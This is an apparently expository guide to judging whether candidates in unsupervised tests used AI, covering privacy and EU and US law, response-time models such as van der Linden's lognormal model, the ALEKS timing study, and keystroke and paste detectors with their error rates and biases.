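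| Keystrokes | Pauses, corrections and the order of writing | High, because the log includes deleted text and a person's typing rhythm |
| Pastes | When a block of text arrived and how long it was | Low for time and length, higher if the software also stores the text |
| Window changes | When the candidate left the test page | Moderate, and much higher if software also records the screen |
| Audio | Fluency, reading rhythm and other voices | High, because it captures the candidate's voice and perhaps other people at home |
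| Video | Delivery, gaze and surroundings | Very high, because it shows the candidate's face, home and sometimes a disability |

Keystroke logs are hard to anonymise, even though they seem less intrusive than video. Edwards's *2024 CS1 Keystroke Data*, a public dataset from Utah State University, comes with a notice that identifying keystrokes may remain despite the researchers' efforts to remove them. A candidate might type a name or password into the wrong window and then delete it, but the log would still contain it. Roh and colleagues note that researchers have also used typing patterns to identify people and infer personal characteristics.

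Before collecting any data, an assessor should be able to name the decision it would inform. For the problem set, time per question and the time and length of each paste may be enough. For the debugging task, a full editing history could be worth collecting if the rule bans AI, but not if candidates may use AI freely. For the teaching demo, candidates already submit a video as their answer, and a second recording of them preparing at home would be hard to justify.

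As few people as possible should have access to the logs, and markers shouldn't see them before grading. The assessor should set a date for deleting the logs, late enough that they are still available if a candidate appeals.

### A baseline from honest work

A signal is useful only if the assessor knows how often honest candidates produce it. Tran and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Hart study in which students could check their own keystroke logs for signs of plagiarism. The check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with starter code that students had pasted in. Testing the check on a few honest sessions first would have revealed the problem.

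An assessor should collect this baseline before real candidates take the task unsupervised, because afterwards nobody can be sure which of them worked honestly. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, avoided this problem by using 5.1 million keystrokes from a programming course that predated large language models. A new task has no such archive, so the assessor has to create a baseline by asking people to do the task under supervision, with the same instructions and software that candidates will have.

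The people who complete the honest test sessions should resemble the candidates, including slow typists, people writing in a second language and users of assistive software. Small samples will reveal only large errors. If none of 30 honest sessions triggers a flag, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). With 300 sessions and no flags, the limit falls to 1%.

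A baseline for each candidate would also help. Davalos and Zhang found that, in both writing and programming, AI contributions arrived in bursts far outside the author's own pattern. A short supervised typing exercise could sample a candidate's usual pattern, although people type differently when copying a sentence, writing an explanation or fixing a program.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes many of these systems as high-risk. Annex III covers AI that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests at educational and vocational institutions, and AI that evaluates candidates in recruitment. A university that used AI to check applications from prospective teaching assistants would therefore come under the recruitment provision, even if all the applicants were its own students.

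High-risk systems are legal, but their providers will have to manage risks, meet accuracy requirements and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them to help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are doing so. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems.

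Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A script that lists every submission completed in under two minutes probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

The Act already bans some analysis of video and audio. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this ban among those that overlap with the high-risk categories. An assessor should not use software that scores a teaching demo for excitement or embarrassment. The ban doesn't cover software that estimates whether the candidate is reading aloud,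 because reading is not an emotion, but such software could still be high-risk.

**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for recording candidates. Consent is usually unsuitable, because it must be freely given and a candidate who needs the job or the place on a course can hardly refuse. Organisations generally need another basis, such as a legitimate interest, and must still explain what they collect and why.

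Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If an exception for contracts or explicit consent applies, the candidate can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Having a reviewer who routinely approves the detector's recommendations may therefore offer little legal protection. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so assessors should check the current text. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps similar safeguards.

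**State laws in the US.** Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants for recorded video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. The employer must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. It must also delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. A teaching demo could plausibly count as a video interview, but the Act does not apply if only people assess it. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring. It also prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended.

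**Disability.** Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires employers and universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate applicants and to give tests in a way that measures the relevant skill instead of an impairment. These duties affect both the rules and what is recorded. Dictation software can insert whole phrases at once, which may look like pasting, and a candidate who stammers may rely on a script. A blanket ban on AI could also exclude tools that a disabled candidate needs in order to write.

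Candidates should therefore be able to request an adjustment before they start, from someone who won't mark their work. The person who later reviews a flag needs to know which signals the adjustment could explain, but does not need the diagnosis.

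## Measuring time per response

Timestamps are the easiest process data to collect and among the least intrusive, but they are hard to interpret. If a candidate solves a four-minute problem in one minute, the assessor needs to know how long honest people take on it, how fast this candidate usually works and how much a person's times vary by chance. When candidates work at home, the assessor also can't tell how much of the recorded time they spent working.

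### Four measures of time

Suppose a candidate opens the debugging task at 19:00:00 and reads the program. They start typing at 19:03:10, stop for dinner at 19:05:00, resume at 19:35:00 and submit a 110-word reply at 19:41:00.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | From the task appearing to the first keystroke or click | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
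| Time per question | From the task appearing to submission | 41 minutes |
| Time per word written | Time per question divided by the number of words | 22 seconds |
| Fit with the questions | Correlation between the candidate's times and the median times of honest people | Needs several questions |

The first two definitions follow *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial that uses logs from an international survey of adults' skills. A very short time to first action can mean that someone started without planning, and a long one can mean that they had trouble with the instructions or the interface. The tutorial warns against interpreting any of these measures alone. A long time with many actions suggests exploration, while the same time with few actions could mean careful thought or an interruption, such as a phone call.

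Time per word is most useful when a long answer arrives very quickly. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) uses an average typing speed of 220 to 260 characters a minute, or roughly 44 to 52 words. At that speed, 110 words take more than two minutes to type, even without pauses to think. A candidate who submits them after 40 seconds almost certainly pasted or dictated the text, though it could still be their own. Time per word doesn't help with the problem set, where an answer may be a single number.

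The fourth measure relies on some questions taking nearly everyone longer than others. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) compares two arbitrarily chosen students on 15 questions from a college test. One took nearly twice as long as the other overall, but their times rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.89. If a candidate's times barely correlate with other people's, something besides the questions may have determined them.

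It's better to judge a candidate's times against times measured in honest sessions than against question difficulty. As van der Linden points out, adding four numbers takes longer than adding two but is hardly any harder. Harder questions took longer in three of the four tests for which he reports the relationship, but tended to take less time in the fourth, the quantitative section of a business school admissions test.

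The logs may also need cleaning. In the skills survey, restarting a task reset its clock to zero, and a single click could create several records. Without a correction for restarts, an answer that took ten minutes can appear to have taken two.

### Elapsed time and working time

The candidate in the debugging example worked for only about 11 of the 41 minutes, reading for three and typing for eight. Anyone who looked at just the total would think the candidate had struggled.

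Keystroke records can give a better estimate. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course, adds up the gaps between keystrokes but discards any longer than five minutes, because the student had probably stopped working. In the example, this method gives about eight minutes. It leaves out dinner, but also the three minutes of reading, which came before the first keystroke.

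The rule would have discarded the half-hour gap whether the candidate was eating, tracing the bug on paper or discussing the program with a chatbot. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) notes that keystroke data can reveal short pauses and long breaks that cruder measures miss. But the data can't show what somebody did during a break.

This problem is worse in asynchronous assessments because candidates choose when to work. Some open a task on Monday to see what it involves and answer it on Thursday. For the teaching demo, an assessor can learn almost nothing from the upload time about how long the candidate prepared. An assessor who wants usable times can show one question at a time and ask candidates to finish the set in one sitting. A strict time limit would bring elapsed time still closer to working time, but would disadvantage slow readers.

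### Why AI use can be fast, slow or even

Copying a question into a chatbot and pasting the answer back can take less time than reading a word problem carefully. A candidate who gets a complete answer to a debugging question this way also doesn't spend time finding the bug or writing an explanation.

Other ways of using AI can be slow. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed four models on engineering questions, with 866 responses from each. The median response took 32 seconds for Grok 4 and 58 seconds for GPT-5. A quarter of Grok 4's responses took more than two minutes, and its slowest took over eight minutes. The questions were much harder than school word problems, the timings include delays in the researchers' software, and newer models may be quicker. Even so, a candidate who waits for a model, reads its explanation and retypes the result could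 easily take longer on a simple question than someone who just solves it.

*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) shows how much individual times with and without AI can overlap. Ten students added features to an existing web application, first without the AI coding assistant Copilot and then with it. On the one task that everyone finished, they averaged 1,286 seconds without Copilot and 837 with it, a fall of 35%. But the standard deviation was about 500 seconds in both conditions. If the times were roughly normal, a randomly chosen time with Copilot would have only a 74% chance of being shorter than one without it, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74. The sample was tiny, and because every student worked without Copilot first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

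Times can also become unusually even. If a candidate copies every problem into a chatbot, the time depends mostly on copying and waiting, so a problem that normally takes six minutes may take about as long as one that normally takes two. Some variation usually remains, because models' response times vary too. In the Iranian exam study, every model took longer on questions with figures and on questions it got wrong, which suggests that harder questions take models longer.

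*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making* uses response times to argue that its participants did not use AI. In one set of experiments, people took an average of 15 seconds to respond after simple dialogues and 28 seconds after complex ones, and longer responses took more time. These patterns make it unlikely that most participants relied on AI. They don't rule out AI use by a minority, because averages can follow the expected pattern even if some people don't.

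Few studies have directly tested timing as a sign of AI-done work. Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance*, studied short written answers by college students training online as tutors, a setting close to the examples here. They judged 899 of 1,635 answers to be AI-written and proposed response time as an additional indicator, but did not test it. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) also describes research on behaviour during examinations as limited. Most statistical methods for detecting odd response times are older than chatbots and were designed for other problems, such as detecting candidates who had seen some of the questions beforehand.

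### Separating the question from the candidate

Van der Linden introduced the model behind many of these methods in 2006, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, which analysed an aptitude test for the US armed services. His later paper derives the model from the ordinary definition of speed. In physics, average speed is distance divided by time. For a test question, the amount of work replaces distance, so:

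speed = work ÷ time, and therefore time = work ÷ speed

Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction. Real times also vary unpredictably, even for the same person on similar questions, so the model adds noise:

log time = the question's time demand − the candidate's speed + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that can differ between questions. Because the logarithm of time is normal, time follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow answers. This suits response times, since there is a limit to how quickly anyone can answer but almost none to how long they can take. On the logarithmic scale, a fall from four minutes to two is the same size as a fall from 60 seconds to 30.

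Suppose the median time on a word problem is 240 seconds for a candidate of average speed, which the model sets at zero. A somewhat faster candidate, with a speed of 0.2, answers in 60 seconds. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

1. The natural logarithm of 240 is 5.48, which is the question's time demand.
2. Subtracting the candidate's speed of 0.2 gives an expected log time of 5.28. This corresponds to about 196 seconds.
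3. The logarithm of the actual time, 60 seconds, is 4.09. This is 1.19 below expectation.
4. Dividing 1.19 by the noise of 0.5 shows that the answer was 2.4 standard deviations faster than expected.

In a normal distribution, about 0.9% of values fall that far below the mean. Among 500 honest candidates with the same speed, 4 or 5 would answer this question in 60 seconds or less. A response time this short is unusual enough to notice, but a large applicant pool will produce several without any AI use.

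Each candidate also has ten chances to be unusually fast, one for each question in the problem set. If every question has the same noise, about 8.5% of honest candidates, or 43 of the 500, will have at least one answer as extreme as this. An assessor who searches everyone's times for a single suspicious answer will therefore find many that came from honest candidates.

The result also depends heavily on the noise. If its standard deviation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 47 of the 500 honest candidates would answer this one question in 60 seconds or less. Interruptions at home can raise the noise this much, since a few very long times increase the estimated spread and make a fast answer look less unusual. The supervised sessions assessors use to collect a baseline should give cleaner estimates, but they may underestimate the noise for candidates working at home.

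Each candidate gives only one answer to the debugging task, so the assessor can't estimate that candidate's speed. They can only compare the time taken with everyone else's, and must allow for differences between people as well as noise. If honest candidates' speeds have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 8 of 500 would finish a typical 240-second task within 60 seconds.

Van der Linden reports that the model fitted several large tests well. In an American accountancy examination, candidates kept a nearly constant pace, apart from a warming-up effect of at most 1.3 seconds on questions that took about a minute on average. Some questions had slightly fewer very fast answers than the model predicted. The model also allows times close to zero, though nobody can read and solve a word problem in two seconds. The true number of honest 60-second answers may therefore be a little below 4 or 5.

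Assessors can use existing methods and software. *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Guo, 2008) used the model to find unusual times on a business school admissions test, and measured its power to detect simulated cheating. *A New Person-Fit Statistic for the Lognormal Model for Response Times* (Sinharay, 2018) presents a simpler check of how well one person's times fit the model. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software that fits the model and looks for outliers. However, a model that fits times from a supervised examination may not fit those from a take-home task, and simulated cheating may not resemble the way people use chatbots.

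### Someone who uses AI throughout

The 60-second answer stood out because the assessor knew the candidate's speed. Usually, the assessor has to estimate speed from the same test. Suppose a candidate uses AI on all ten problems and takes half the usual time on each. Their log times are 0.69 below the typical values, so the model estimates their speed as 0.69. Given that speed, none of the ten answers is unexpectedly fast.

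The AI user's speed might attract attention, but honest candidates also differ in speed. If their speeds have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 21 of 500 honest candidates work at least as fast as the AI user, so response times alone can't distinguish the AI user from them.

A candidate who uses AI on only some questions is easier to notice, though the AI answers still distort the estimate of their speed. For example, a candidate might work at average speed on seven problems and use AI on the other three, taking a quarter of the usual time on each. The three fast answers raise the candidate's estimated speed from 0 to 0.42. Each fast answer is then 1.9 standard deviations faster than expected, instead of 2.8, and the seven answers done without AI look slightly slow. Measuring the candidate's speed under supervision on similar questions would avoid this distortion.

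Newer models are designed to detect a change of pace partway through a test. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (Wallin and Bhaktha, 2026) extends the lognormal model so that each person's response times can shift up or down after a certain point. The method gives a probability for each possible change-point, so an assessor can see how uncertain the result is. It could help detect a candidate who turns to AI halfway through, but not one who uses AI from the first question, because there would be no change to detect.

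A change of pace is also common among people with no apparent reason to cheat. Wallin and Bhaktha tried their model on data from 256 chess players solving 20 problems, and about 15% showed a change. They list fatigue, effort, new strategies and time limits as ordinary causes. Ten word problems would also give the method much less data than 20 chess problems.

Uniform response times can sometimes distinguish AI users from fast workers. Under the lognormal model, plotting an honest candidate's log response times against the questions' time demands should give a slope of about 1, however fast the candidate works. If a candidate spends about a minute on every question, the slope will be near 0.

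With ten questions, though, the slope is imprecise. Suppose most of the questions typically take between two and a half and six and a half minutes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log time, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The slope will then fall between about 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of honest candidates, and usually between −0.6 and 0.6 for candidates whose times don't depend on the question at all. These ranges overlap only a little, so the measure looks promising in theory. It would work less well with real AI users, because they take longer to copy long questions and wait longer for answers to hard ones. It would also work less well if the questions all took similar times.

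Able people are not consistently fast or slow, so fast, correct answers are an unreliable warning sign. Across five ability tests that van der Linden reviews, the correlation between speed and ability ranged from −0.65 to 0.30. He suggests that able people speed up when time is short and slow down when they have plenty. If so, a very fast high score would be somewhat more surprising in an untimed task.

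*Towards an intelligent assessment system for evaluating the development of algorithmic thinking* (2025), a study of Swiss schoolchildren, found above-average scores at both very short and very long completion times. It suggests that familiarity or strong intuition explains the high scores at short times. A former maths tutor could plausibly answer ten word problems very quickly and get them all right.

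### The ALEKS study

Timing gives much stronger evidence about large groups. ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, serves more than four million students a year. Rismanchian and colleagues used its logs in the study that found faster work on word problems in unsupervised placement tests. Their main analysis covers 3.2 million learning interactions from practice by students from Grade 5 to college, between mid-2015 and the third quarter of 2025.

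They compared word problems, which students can copy into a chatbot as text, with graph problems, which require students to interpret a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were using AI, times should have fallen mainly for word problems, whereas they should have fallen for both types if students had become quicker or ALEKS had become easier to use.

The researchers averaged the logarithm of learning time for each topic in each quarter. They then removed lasting differences between topics and changes that affected all topics in a quarter. They used what remained to estimate how much the gap between word and graph problems changed per quarter after ChatGPT's release.

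Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters (95% interval 19% to 34%). The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Times on graph problems stayed stable at every age. One would expect this age pattern from AI use, because older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots.

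Before ChatGPT, the time college students took on word problems relative to graph problems had been rising slowly. If that rise would otherwise have continued, the fall was closer to 36%. The researchers use the lower figure, partly because the earlier rise may have been cyclical.

The strongest check comes from the placement tests, using 12.2 million response times on 70 questions. The relative fall was 11.6% in unsupervised tests (95% interval 6.5% to 16.3%) and almost exactly zero in supervised tests (95% interval from a 3% fall to a 3% rise). One resampling method did not confirm the unsupervised result (p = 0.50). The researchers argue that this method is unreliable for data with this structure, and three other approaches gave p-values below 0.001.

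The researchers also examined whether students remembered what they had practised. About one question in 30 on the placement test is an extra retention question, chosen at random instead of by the software that adapts the test to each student. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. A fall of this size would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

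Students therefore seemed to know less about word problems when supervised and more when unsupervised. AI use explains this reversal well, whereas a change in the curriculum or the students would probably affect both settings. The supervised retention result is less certain than the timing results, because it is based on only 6,698 observations and its interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall. The learning and retention data also come from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed were the ones who forgot.

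The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and four of the five work for McGraw Hill, but AI use is still the most plausible explanation.

### Why the group pattern cannot identify a person

The ALEKS averages are precise because chance differences between people mostly cancel out over 1.2 million college learning attempts, but an assessor looking at one candidate may have only ten answers.

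Suppose a problem set has five word problems and five graph problems, and the noise on each is 0.5. An assessor could repeat the comparison for one candidate by adjusting for each question's usual time, then subtracting the candidate's average log time on graph problems from their average on word problems. Chance alone would give this difference a standard deviation of 0.32. A 26.9% fall equals 0.31 on the log scale, so about one honest candidate in six would show a fall at least that large. The true proportion would be higher because some people are better at word problems than at graphs.

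The raw ALEKS times vary even more. The standard deviation of log learning time among college students was 0.93, so the 26.9% fall is only about a third of a standard deviation. A good model could remove the part of this spread that comes from differences between topics and students.

The difference of a third of a standard deviation is an average that includes students who didn't use AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI on one person. The table below shows three mixtures of students who did and didn't use AI that would produce the same 26.9% fall. It also gives the AUROC that a detector based on raw time would have for each mixture if log times were normal and equally spread in both groups.

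| Share of attempts using AI | Fall in typical time for those attempts | AUROC of raw time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.99 |

The detector would be weak in the first case and nearly perfect in the last. The study can't show which case is closest to the truth, so it doesn't estimate how accurately timing would identify an individual. Researchers would need to know which attempts involved AI to make that estimate.

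The ALEKS result can still help an organisation that runs its own tests. If times on word problems fall from one recruitment round to the next while times on graph problems hold steady, it has reason to suspect that AI use is growing and to check the task again, which it can do without accusing anyone.

### Innocent causes of unusual times

Most innocent causes of odd times resemble some form of AI use.

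| Innocent cause | What the times may look like | AI use that may look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Fast, correct answers on familiar topics | Copying answers from a chatbot |
| Interruption | One very long time among ordinary ones | A long exchange with a chatbot |
| Drafting offline | A long wait, then a whole answer within seconds | Pasting in a finished AI reply |
| Dictation software | Many words per minute | Pasting AI text in sections |
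| Screen reader or other slow input | A late first action and long times throughout | Waiting for a model and retyping its answers |
| Reading in a second language | Slow on wordy questions, normal on numerical ones | Pasting long questions into a model and studying its answers |
| Reading ahead | A slow first question, then faster ones | Turning to AI after the first question |
| Guessing or giving up | Very fast answers, mostly wrong | Copying answers from a weak model |

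Prior knowledge is a particular problem for employers, because they often hope to find it. A candidate who has taught `while` loops for years may recognise a beginner's bug at once and write a reply they have given many times, and a rule that flags fast responses would then flag one of the best applicants.

A candidate with an unreliable connection may draft in a word processor to avoid losing their work, and a careful writer may prefer to draft on paper. The assessor sees a long period without typing followed by a finished answer, just as if the candidate had pasted an AI reply. If the assessor wants to use timing, the instructions should tell candidates to write in the answer box, and the software should save their work automatically.

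The lognormal model also handles second-language readers poorly, because it gives each person only one speed. A candidate who reads English slowly but calculates quickly will be slow on word problems and fast on purely numerical ones, so their times will fit the model poorly even though they worked honestly. Comparing them with other second-language readers would help, but an assessor may have too few to estimate typical times, and may not know who they are.

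People also approach the same task in different ways. In Van der Linden's example of a reading test, some people study the whole passage first, while others go back and forth between the passage and the questions. In a debugging task, one candidate reads the entire program before typing anything, while another begins the reply immediately and revises it after finding the bug. Their times to first action could differ by several minutes even if they finish together.

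An assessor can learn about some of these causes by including an optional question at the end of the task about whether the candidate took a break, drafted elsewhere or had technical trouble. Some candidates will answer dishonestly, but an explanation given before anyone has raised a concern is more useful than one a worried candidate has to reconstruct weeks later.

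## Reading keystrokes, pastes and window changes

Two candidates can take the same time to answer a question and produce very different keystroke logs. Suppose each spends eight minutes typing a 110-word debugging reply. One writes a sentence, deletes half of it, goes back to add a line number and pauses before explaining why the loop never ends. The other types the reply from start to finish with almost no corrections.

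### How composing differs from copying

*Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard model in writing research, in which people plan ideas, put them into words, type them and revise. Someone who retypes a finished text can skip most of the planning and revising, so copying should involve shorter pauses, fewer changes and longer bursts, which are stretches of typing with no pause longer than about two seconds.

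A 2024 experiment with argumentative essays, which Roh and colleagues summarise, found large differences of this kind. The figures below are averages per essay.

| Measure | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Pause length, counting gaps over 0.2 seconds | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Number of pauses inside words | 409 | 765 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
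| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Final text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |

People who compose tend to pause before a sentence to decide what to say, while people who copy pause more often in the middle of a word, probably because they can hold only a little of the source in memory. But individuals vary a lot. The standard deviation for insertions among composers was 344 characters, more than the average, so many honest writers must have inserted very little.

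Pauses may also depend on what the person is writing. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes scoring each word's difficulty, for example by how hard it is to predict from the preceding words, and calculating the rank correlation between that score and the pause before the word. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer pauses always came before harder words, and 0 would mean no relationship. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

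This measure compares each writer's pauses with their other pauses, so it doesn't penalise slow typists. However, the two ranges come from different datasets, with different people doing different tasks, and Condrey works for a vendor, Writerslogic. A classifier that combined an approximation of this correlation with six other features reached an AUROC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers, which is useful but leaves many errors.

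### Building a detector

Most copy-typing detectors work in roughly the same way.

1. The software records when the candidate presses and releases each key.
2. It converts the log into features, such as those in the table. If a candidate types 750 characters and the finished reply has 600, the final text is 80% of everything typed.
3. Researchers collect logs from people they know were composing and people they know were copying.
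4. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. A random forest, for example, builds many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the person deleted more than 20 words, and the trees then vote.
5. The researchers test the detector on logs that it hasn't seen.
6. Someone chooses a score above which the detector flags a submission.

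The results depend heavily on the fifth step. A detector may do well on new answers from people whose typing was in its training data but badly on answers from other people. It may also learn habits specific to one type of question. An assessor screening applicants needs a detector that works on new people and, unless it was trained on the same task, on new questions.

### Results in the laboratory

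In the essay experiment, a random forest classified 99% of the 300 test essays correctly. But the copying was unusually pure. The copyists were told to retype every word of other people's essays, which the page displayed next to the answer box. None of the text came from AI. A candidate using a chatbot might cut a paragraph, change an example or stop to check whether the answer makes sense.

The researchers also recruited different people as composers and copyists, at different times, so the detector may have partly learned differences between the two groups. It misclassified some honest writers who had made almost no insertions, which might happen when a fluent writer has a clear plan.

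Kundu and colleagues avoided the second problem by having the same 40 students answer four questions alone and, in a later session, write with help from the internet and AI tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers also reused two older datasets in which people typed freely and retyped set texts. They trained a neural network and tested it under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Test | Accuracy | False positive rate |
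|---|---|---|
| Free typing against retyping, within one older dataset | 85.7% | 23.9% |
| The 40 students, with and without AI | 81.0% | 28.2% |
| The 40 students, after training only on the older datasets | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| New people, all datasets combined | 63.6% to 66.5% | 39.6% to 39.9% |

The highest accuracy, 85.7%, came from a dataset that didn't involve AI, in which participants retyped a speech by Steve Jobs. The detector flagged about two in five honest samples from people who weren't in its training data, which would make it useless for screening applicants.

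Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, extended this work with 90 more participants, mostly students on a course about language models. These participants paraphrased AI answers instead of copying them. On new writers and new text, the detectors had F1 scores between 64% and 96%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases that the detector catches. With such a wide range, an assessor has little idea what to expect. In both studies, participants worked alone first and with AI second, so practice may account for some of the difference in their typing.

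Rajesh Kumar, who worked on both studies, thinks the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases on its own and that the ideas "need to be tested in the wild" (Ferlazzo, 2026, *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*).

Roh, Kumar and colleagues separated copying from paraphrasing. They had 69 Korean university students answer six questions in each of three ways: composing their own answers, paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers, and retyping ChatGPT's answers word for word. A researcher checked that the students followed the instructions. The best detector gave these results on students who weren't in its training data.

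| What the student did | Classified as composed | Classified as paraphrased | Classified as copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Paraphrased ChatGPT | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Copied ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Paraphrasing was the hardest to detect because a person who rewords an AI answer still has to choose words and revise sentences. The detector still did far better than 18 Korean speakers who read the finished texts without seeing the logs. These readers recognised 42% of the paraphrased answers and 49% of the copied ones.

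The 5% false positive rate is the lowest from six combinations of features and algorithms. The other five wrongly classified between 9.5% and 17% of the honest samples. Each sample also pooled a student's answers to all six questions, or roughly 600 to 720 words. A 110-word debugging reply would give a detector about a sixth as much typing to analyse.

Changing the type of question also reduced accuracy. Roh and colleagues trained detectors on simpler questions, such as naming two historical figures, and tested them on harder ones that called for evaluation or new ideas, then did the reverse. Detectors based on the timing of individual keys fell below 72% accuracy in every case, while those based on pauses, bursts and deletions stayed between 81% and 87%. An assessor would therefore have to retest a detector trained on essays before using it on debugging replies.

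### Duolingo's real test takers

*Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses better data than studies of laboratory volunteers, who gain nothing by cheating. The data come from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home to prove their English. Duolingo supervises the test by recording video and the screen, and both software and people review each session. In the writing task, test takers have 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type an answer. They can't paste, so anyone using an outside text has to retype it.

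The researchers used 138,000 responses from January to August 2024, including 12,000 from sessions with confirmed cheating. They left out responses shorter than 100 characters. For each keystroke, the detector receives four durations: how long the person held the key, and the time since the previous keystroke measured from release to press, press to press and release to release. It also receives the length of the text and the position of the cursor, which show whether someone is adding to the end or going back to revise.

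The software replaces each key with a category, such as typing, deleting or moving the cursor, and records whether it was punctuation. The detector doesn't receive the letters the person typed, so it can't rely on the wording of the answer.

A neural network then analyses the keystrokes in order. Its first part condenses short runs of typing into a sequence one-eighth as long. Its second part is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, which can relate events that are far apart in the session. The order of events mattered a great deal. The better of two simpler models, which used only summary figures such as the average pause and number of deletions, had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 13% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. The full network had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 41%.

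The detector has an AUROC of 0.95, but it would catch only 41% of known cases if Duolingo kept false positives at 1%. At that rate, Duolingo could flag only responses that scored higher than 99% of honest ones, and the other 59% of known cases fell below that threshold.

Even the 41% applies only to people whom Duolingo had already caught in other ways. Duolingo counted a response as copied if its reviewers confirmed outside help using both an AI detector's signal and video evidence. This makes it less likely that honest responses were counted as copied, but anyone whose text looked human or who showed no sign of cheating on camera wouldn't be among the 12,000 known cases. Some of those people might even be among the 126,000 supposedly honest ones, and the study can't show how many of them the keystroke detector would catch.

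The false positive rate also differed by region. At the 1% setting, the detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest responses from Eastern Asia and 1.5% from Southern Asia, but only 0.2% from Northern America. An honest response from Eastern Asia was about twelve times as likely to be flagged as one from Northern America. Niu and colleagues describe the regional differences as small because the detector cleared at least 97% of honest responses in every major region. Different typing habits could explain the differences, as could undetected copying among the responses that Duolingo treated as honest. An assessor with international applicants would need to find out which before relying on such a detector.

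Niu and colleagues want people to confirm the network's results, and acknowledge that its scores come without explanations. A reviewer knows that the typing looked unusual, but not which pauses or corrections made it so.

### Pastes

If candidates can paste, an assessor can see directly when a block of text arrived and how long it was. Davalos and Zhang tested whether this is enough to identify someone who has AI do the whole task. They used 1,447 real sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from an AI model. They had no logs of people pasting complete AI answers, so they simulated 400 such sessions. Each simulated writer pasted 90% to 98% of the text in one to three blocks, then made light edits.

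The largest burst was typically about 1,500 characters in the simulated sessions and 170 to 240 in the real ones. Flagging any session with a burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. A classifier that also used pauses and variation caught nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged one real session.

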